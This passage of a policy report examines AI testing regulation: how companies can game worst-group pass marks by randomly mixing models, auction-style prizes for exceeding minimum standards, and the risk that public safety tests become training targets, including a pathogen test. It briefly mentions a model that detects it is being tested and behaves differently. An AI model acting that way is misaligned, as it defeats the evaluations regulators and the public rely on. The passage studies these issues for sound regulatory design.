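| Model 2 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Random switching | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The combination passes even though the company hasn't improved either model. Singh and colleagues prove that a regulator can sort companies perfectly only if every mixture of failing systems also fails. (The set of failing results must also include its own boundary. Mathematicians call such a set a credal set.) For a rule based on a score *r*, where a higher score is better, any mixture of systems *P* and *Q* must satisfy

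*r(mixture) ≤ the larger of r(P) and r(Q)*

The worst-group score violates this condition, because the mixture scores 75% and each model scores 60%. An average always satisfies it, since a mixture's average lies between the averages of the models in it. A weighted average that counts one group more heavily also satisfies it, as long as the regulator fixes the weights in advance.

Checklists are usually vulnerable to gaming. China's chatbot test, for example, requires a model to refuse at least 95% of one set of questions and at most 5% of another. A model that refuses 98% of the first set and 7% of the second fails, and so does one that refuses 93% and 2%. But a chatbot that uses each model for half the questions in each set would refuse 95.5% and 4.5% on average, which passes.

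Both ways of closing the loophole have drawbacks. If the regulator required an average accuracy of 70%, Model 1 and Model 2 would each pass on their own, leaving one group with 60% accuracy. The regulator could instead keep the worst-group rule and also reject every result that a mixture of failing models could produce. But a company could mix a model scoring just under 100% in one group and just under 70% in the other with one that scores the reverse, and get almost 85% in both. The regulator would therefore have to reject even a single model that scored 84% in both groups, although that is well above the original requirement.

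It is debatable whether random switching is cheating. People in both groups really would get the right answer 75% of the time, so a regulator that cares only about accuracy in each group might be satisfied. Switching is more troubling if the rule was meant to force the company to fix a flaw, or if two identical applicants could get different decisions by chance. Singh and colleagues show which rules companies can get around by mixing models, but regulators still have to decide whether that matters.

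The result also depends on the assumptions that companies respond rationally to expected profits and that test results reflect how the system normally behaves. It therefore does not cover a model that detects a test and behaves differently.

### Paying companies to beat the minimum

A pass mark gives a company little reason to do better than pass. Ambec and colleagues give the example of American power stations, which had no incentive under older rules to remove more than 90% of the sulphur dioxide from high-sulphur coal. A later system of tradable permits gave them one, because cleaner plants needed fewer permits.

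Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to AI in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. If a regulator approves every model that meets a minimum standard, a rational company spends exactly enough to meet it, or stays out if the market isn't worth the cost. They add a prize. The regulator first rejects the models that fail, then pairs the rest at random and rewards the better model in each pair, perhaps with a tax credit or faster approval, though both models can go on sale. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because the losers can't recover what they spent.

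If *p* is the cost of meeting the minimum, *v* is what the prize is worth to a company, and *F(v)* is the share of competitors that value it less, the company's best spending is

*p + v × F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz*

Suppose every company finds it worthwhile to enter and values the prize at between $0 and $10 million, with all values equally likely. A company that values it at $6 million should spend $1.8 million more than the minimum. It then has a 60% chance of winning, worth $3.6 million on average, which is more than the extra spending. The prize also attracts some companies that would otherwise have stayed out.

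In Bornstein and colleagues' calculations, the auction raised spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with a simple pass mark. These figures come from invented distributions of what companies stand to gain, so they illustrate the theory but don't forecast what real companies would do. The theory also rests on several assumptions:

- The regulator can keep a failing model off the market.
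- The company and the regulator test the model on the same kind of data.
- A more compliant model always costs more to build.
- A single score can sum up compliance.
- Companies act rationally and know roughly how much the prize is worth to their rivals.

Bornstein and colleagues tested the assumption that safer AI costs more to develop, using software that classifies faces by gender. As they raised the share of minority faces in the training data from 5% to 50%, a measure of unfairness fell from 22.55 to 9.38. Extra data costs money, so this supports the assumption for one kind of unfairness, but other safety problems may be cheap to fix.

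The most doubtful assumption is that a single score would measure the right thing. If it doesn't, a prize will make companies compete harder on the wrong thing. For example, an auction based on New York's impact ratio would reward software that selected people at random. Governments would therefore need a sound test before offering the prize, and they don't have one for most of the serious risks from AI.

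### When a safety test becomes a training target

The opposite worry is that required tests will speed up AI development. Developers can use an automatic test to find failures to fix, or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. O'Keefe and Frazier warn that under their own proposal, someone could use the government's approved pathogen test to train a model to engineer pathogens.

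A developer could train a model on a hacking test without bad intentions and sell the result, because a model that is good at finding flaws in software is worth a lot to companies that want to fix them. Research on elicitation can have a similar effect. If evaluators discover how to get a model to complete longer tasks, customers can use the same techniques.

The evidence that this already happens is indirect. China's standard lets companies train on their own test questions. The aim there is safer answers, but the same procedure would work for a test of ability.

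Required tests could speed up AI development by giving developers targets to train towards, but the effect is probably modest. Developers already learn what to improve from plenty of benchmarks and paying customers. Models have already beaten the British institute's hardest hacking test, although Britain has no law requiring such tests. Trials with human volunteers also make poor training targets, because each result takes days. The risk is greatest for tests that are public, automatically graded and close to something customers want. Governments can reduce it by keeping the questions private, as the EU and NIST plan to do with some of theirs.

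A testing duty restrains capabilities only if failing has consequences. The UN's car tests meet that condition, but the Illinois audits don't. The EU's Code is in between, because companies set their own risk levels.

Even strict limits on release may leave a model's abilities intact. A company whose model fails a hacking test could train it to refuse harmful requests and then sell it, which may protect the public if the safeguards hold. The company could also keep the model for its own use, including research on its next model. Of the three proposals in Congress, the SAFE AI Act deals with this most directly because it covers internal use.
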